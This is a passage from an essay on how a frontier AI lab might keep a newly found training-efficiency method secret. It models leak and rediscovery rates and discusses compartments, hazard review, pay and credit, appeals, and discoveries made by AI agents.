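| 20 | 2.86 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 3.64 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

When *r* is 1, telling 20 people instead of 500 adds about seven and a half months of exclusivity. Cutting the group from 20 to 5 adds only three and a half weeks, because with 20 people rediscovery is already ten times as likely as a leak. If excluding those 15 people would delay the work by a month, the lab should include them.

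The answer depends on *r*. If outsiders would find the change within about three months (*r* = 4), even the cut from 500 people to 20 gains only a month. If they would need about four years (*r* = 0.25), the cut from 20 to 5 gains at most nine months, because a better method may replace Ruth's before anyone rediscovers it. If that happens at a rate of 0.5 a year, the gain is only six weeks.

Both *p* and *r* are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on *p*. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the yearly chance of a leak per person from three secrets that eventually came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million, so the 0.005 in the table is about 20 times his highest. With his highest estimate and *r* = 1, a lab that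 told 500 people would lose only about five weeks of exclusivity compared with one that told 20, and there would be little reason to set up a compartment.

A frontier lab has good reasons to assume a higher *p*. Grimes wanted a lower bound on *p*, so he counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA staff. He also counted only leaks that exposed a secret to the public, whereas Ruth's lab loses its exclusivity if one rival quietly learns the method. Lab employees have friends at competitors and can move there freely. These reasons don't show that 0.005 is right, so a lab should redo the calculation with several values.

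Guesses about *r* are no better founded. Outsiders took about 2 to 16 years to rediscover the secret cryptographic methods of the 1970s, which suggests a rate between 0.06 and 0.5, but AI research is much more crowded. Buck puts the value of inside information at 2.5 months. If an ordinary lab secret lasted only that long, *r* would be almost 5, though he was judging how useful such information is for safety work. Researchers may also wrongly assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone, a mistake that *We summarized the top info hazard articles and made a* warns against. It would help to ask several people who know about the change to guess *r* separately before they discuss it.

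Leaks also aren't truly independent. A hacker who copies the lab's code gets the change no matter how few people the lab has told, so part of the risk belongs in *r*. Leaks can also cluster within a careless team. Grimes's own formula replaces *np* with 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which never exceeds one leak a year. The formula is hard to justify if people leak independently, but it roughly shows the effect of clustering. With 500 people it gives 0.52 years of exclusivity instead of 0.29, so cutting the group to 20 people adds under five months instead of seven and a half.

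### The first day

Ruth needs a contact who can act the same day. *Information hazards why you should care and what you can do* instead advises anyone who has a dangerous idea to find three trusted people who reason well about extinction risk, ask them whom to tell next, and then tell more people in stages. That may suit an independent researcher, but at a lab it would add three people to the list without giving any of them the power to restrict a file. A single coordinator, as at Conjecture, would be better.

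The coordinator starts by listing who knows, asking Ruth and each of the four colleagues whom they have told, including friends outside the company, and where they have written anything down. Nobody had asked the four to keep quiet, and people who fear punishment will leave names off the list. Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior leaders, but treats mistakes differently. A lab could tell the five at the outset that it makes the same distinction.

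The coordinator then asks them not to tell anyone else for one week. A fixed end date makes the request easier to accept and means the coordinator must find out quickly whether the change works. The code and results go into a folder that only people on the list can open. Ruth also writes a dated description of what she found, which will settle any later dispute about credit.

All of this should look routine. If the coordinator deletes a chat thread that 60 people can read, or locks a shared code repository in the middle of the afternoon, people will wonder what was in it. If Ruth wrote in the thread only that a run had gone surprisingly well, it is better to leave the message alone. If she pasted in the changed lines, the coordinator should remove them despite the attention this may attract, and check who has already opened the thread. Code repositories keep old versions, so moving the latest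 file is not enough.

### The first week

The next step is to check whether the gain is real. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training, against AdamW, a standard one. Many reported speed-ups existed mainly because researchers had tuned the old method less carefully than the new one. Comparisons early in training could also mislead, because the ranking often changed later. The best alternatives gave modest speed-ups, which fell to 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion parameters. If Ruth's gain shrank to 1.1-fold, it would be worth about a month of ordinary progress instead of two years.

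A small team can avoid these mistakes in a few steps:

1. An engineer who has no stake in the result tunes the old method as thoroughly as Ruth tuned hers.
2. The team trains pairs of models, one with each method, at three or more levels of compute, and compares them only when training has finished.
3. For each new model, the team works out how much compute the old method would need to reach the same performance, then divides by what the new model used.
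4. The team checks how the ratio changes with scale.

The third step resembles the calculation Davidson thinks labs already use. To avoid the bias he describes, the team should compare the methods at the same levels of compute. If the ratio falls from 9 to 4 to 2 as the runs get larger, the change will probably help little at the frontier. If it rises, as the transformer's advantage did, 9 may be an underestimate.

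Two of Ruth's four colleagues, who are all already on the list, could do most of this work. Adding the coordinator, an independent engineer, a safety researcher, a security officer and the head of research would bring the number of people who know to ten by the end of the week.

While the tests run, the safety researcher and the coordinator judge the hazard. The most developed published method for doing this comes from biology, in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for a RAND research centre. Before a project begins, its leader fills in a short form that takes under half an hour, and can skip most of it if they expect no hazardous information. If the project is approved, the team completes a longer form, which takes about an hour, within eight weeks of starting and no later than halfway through the project.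 The team repeats both forms at the end to catch hazards that nobody expected.

The answers include scores for how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. A five-by-five grid turns these scores into one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work proceeds normally, while riskier work may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data. In rare cases the centre may stop a project. An independent review group helps managers decide, so the researchers do not decide alone.

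Ruth's lab could not copy this unchanged. Atanda and colleagues were deciding what to publish, whereas the lab has to decide which employees to tell, and eight weeks is too long when someone can pass on the secret in one sentence. They tested the questions on invented scenarios and on RAND's own projects, which shows that people can fill in the forms but not that the scores predict harm. Still, a quick first check that clears harmless results, a reviewer from outside the team and a second assessment at the end would be useful for algorithmic insights.

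Ruth's change would score highly for likelihood of misuse, because anyone who heard it could apply it without a large engineering team. The remaining barrier is chips, and the change lowers that too: a model that needed 9,000 chips for a three-month training run would need 1,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that anyone trying to detect dangerous training has to monitor more computing power as algorithms improve.

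The lab also has to consider its own use of the method. Under the common limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan and Pachocki have discussed, it could reach the next limit with a ninth of the planned compute, perhaps before its safety work was ready. Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gap in ability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The safety researcher should therefore ask for tests of a model that has completed all its training.

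If the gain has disappeared by the end of the week, the lab drops the restriction. If it has held up, a compartment open only to a named list of people, roughly RAND's level 3, seems the right choice, since there is no time to build level 5 facilities.

### The first quarter

After that, the lab has to tell the people who can make the method work in a full training run. The exclusivity formula roughly estimates how much exclusivity the lab loses by telling each of them. With 20 people informed and *r* = 1, telling one more shortens expected exclusivity by about a day and a half. An engineer who will save the project a week is easily worth that loss, but a manager who only wants to be kept informed probably isn't. If *r* were 0.25, the loss would be about 15 days, and if it were 4, less than three hours. A day of exclusivity is not worth exactly as much as a day of faster work, but comparing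 the two shows whether it is worth arguing over one more person.

The simple formula assumes that the number of people informed stays constant. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) explains that when this number grows, the lab has to add up the risk period by period. Suppose 20 people know for the first three months and 200 for the rest of the year. With *p* = 0.005 and *r* = 1, the chance that the change is still exclusive at the end of the year is 17 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the list stays at 20 and 14 per cent if 200 people know from the start. A brief restriction followed by wide access therefore protects the change during the first few months but does little in the long term.

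Releasing a model trained with the method would give rivals another clue. Ho and colleagues tested their public scale on simulated data and found that it could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations where nothing had changed. A rival who noticed such a jump might start looking for the cause, though the jump alone would not show them what Ruth did.

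The lab should set a review date when it creates the compartment, and three months is a sensible interval. With 20 people informed and *r* = 1, there is a 24 per cent chance that someone else has the method by then. The restriction should lapse on that date unless the coordinator can give reasons to renew it. Under wartime patent secrecy, by contrast, restrictions stayed in place unless they were lifted. Someone on the list should check new papers and rival models for signs of the same idea. If another group publishes it, the lab can lift the restriction that week.

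### Credit, pay and promotion

Ruth's best work is now hidden from most of the people who decide on promotions, and from any future employer. Leo Szilard recognised this problem in 1940, when he asked for extra pay for young physicists who could not publish. Ruth's dated description protects her claim to the discovery, but it will not help her career until somebody can read it.

The lab can put one senior researcher who knows about the change on Ruth's promotion panel and authorize that person to tell the other members how important it is. It can also pay her a bonus as soon as the replication succeeds. If, to take an invented example, the change cut the cost of training an equally good model from $450 million to $50 million, even a very large bonus would be small compared with the savings. The bonus would also give her less reason to accept a rival's offer.

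The bonus should depend on the size of the replicated gain, not on how secret the lab makes it, so that researchers have no reason to exaggerate the danger of their results. Colleagues who helped should share the money and the credit, including any who later leave the compartment. Ruth and the lab should also agree in writing on when she may publish and what she may say about the work before then. For example, she could say that she worked on training efficiency, which reveals almost nothing, but saying that she made training nine times cheaper would prompt competitors to look for the method.

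### What colleagues may know, and who can appeal

People outside the compartment will notice that Ruth has stopped talking about her work and that some of her colleagues have joined her. The lab need only tell them that the project is restricted, who runs it, when the restriction comes up for review and how to ask for access. It should not invent a cover story, as officials did at Oak Ridge. Researchers who found out would have good reason to doubt whatever managers told them next.

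Anthropic could redact evidence, but METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. A frontier lab could follow this precedent internally. If managers cancel a team's experiment because Ruth's method has made it pointless, they can tell the team that the decision rests on restricted information without saying what it is. This is frustrating to hear, but better than letting the team spend two months on the experiment or giving them a false reason.

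Somebody inside the compartment should read other teams' plans and look for such cases. That person can also spot a team that is about to find the same change independently. The lab should usually bring that team in, because the team will soon know anyway.

Ruth should be able to appeal if she thinks the restriction is unnecessary, and so should any engineer who has been refused access. Safety staff need the same right, on top of any reports the lab must make to its overseers. Someone who does not work for the head of the project should hear appeals and answer them within a week. The chief executive may have a commercial interest in keeping the method secret, so an independent reviewer like the one Atanda and colleagues propose would be fairer.

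### The case for doing less

Most claims like Ruth's will turn out to be wrong or overstated. If the lab created a compartment for each one, researchers would spend their time managing lists of worthless secrets and would learn to ignore them. They might also stop reporting promising results early, for fear of losing control of them. The lab would then hear about a real breakthrough only after many more people knew.

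Resentment is another danger. Suppose one of the four colleagues gave Ruth the idea and the lab then excluded him from the project. He already knows the secret, so excluding him doesn't protect it, and it gives him a reason to leave or talk. The lab will usually do better to offer such a person a role in the project.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A few lines of training code can affect every later stage of training. If a model becomes unstable after six weeks, the engineers on duty will look for the cause in the code they can see. Someone who knows about the change has to be available throughout any run that uses it, or the lab could lose more time to one bug than it gains from the compartment. Telling all the engineers responsible for the run is probably better, even if that expands the list to 40 people. With *r* = 1, expanding it from 20 to 40 shortens expected exclusivity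 by about four weeks.

The strongest argument against a compartment is that others may soon find the method anyway. If *r* is 4 or more, a compartment gains the lab about a month at best, and asking people not to discuss the change outside the company might work as well. The one-week pause is still worthwhile, because it has few downsides and the lab cannot estimate *r* until it knows what Ruth has found. The full compartment should wait until another engineer has reproduced the gain.

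### When AI agents make the discovery

Suppose instead that AI agents found the change overnight while running experiments and recorded it in logs that 500 employees can open. Such cases could soon become common. According to Lorica's summary, METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027.

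On the first day, the coordinator can no longer ask the discoverer whom it has told, so the list of people who know has to come from records of who opened the logs. If only six of the 500 people with access opened them, *n* is still 6. Closing the logs quickly matters more than it did in Ruth's case, and the change is easier to disguise if the lab routinely limits access to the results of automated experiments. The safety staff who monitor the agents must keep their access, because without the logs they would find it harder to notice an agent misbehaving.

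Copies of the logs may also feed other systems. The agents may save notes to a shared memory that other agents search, a program may write daily summaries, and the lab may be collecting the logs as training data for its next model. The coordinator has to stop each of these before it spreads the change to people or models outside the compartment. If a model has already trained on the logs, the lab should assume that anyone who can use that model might be able to obtain the method.

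Even a perfect clean-up would not prevent another group of agents from finding the change. The lab can measure this risk, which it could not do with a human discoverer, by giving the same research problem to fresh agents that have no access to the logs and counting how often they succeed. If three of 20 attempts find the change at $50,000 each (again, invented figures), a rediscovery costs about $330,000 on average. The lab should repeat the test with the best model that outsiders can use. If that model also succeeds, *r* is probably high and a strict compartment would waste effort. If only the lab's unreleased model can find the change, the secret may last until a rival has a comparable model, and the lab should restrict who can set that model to work on similar problems.

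Every successful attempt at the test creates another log containing the secret, so the test and any agents that help with the replication should run inside the compartment.

Agents may also report far more breakthroughs than human researchers do, most of them false. No coordinator could investigate 50 claims a night. The lab could have a program rerun the experiment behind each claim at two scales, keep the results in restricted logs for a few days, and alert a person only when the gain exceeds a set size. A twofold threshold would flag gains worth more than about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, but it would miss a method that shows little benefit until the training run is very large.

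The AI agents don't need to be compensated for keeping the result secret, but the employee who designed the search still deserves credit, as does anyone who recognised that one result among thousands was real. Without credit, employees would have little reason to read the logs carefully or report what they found.
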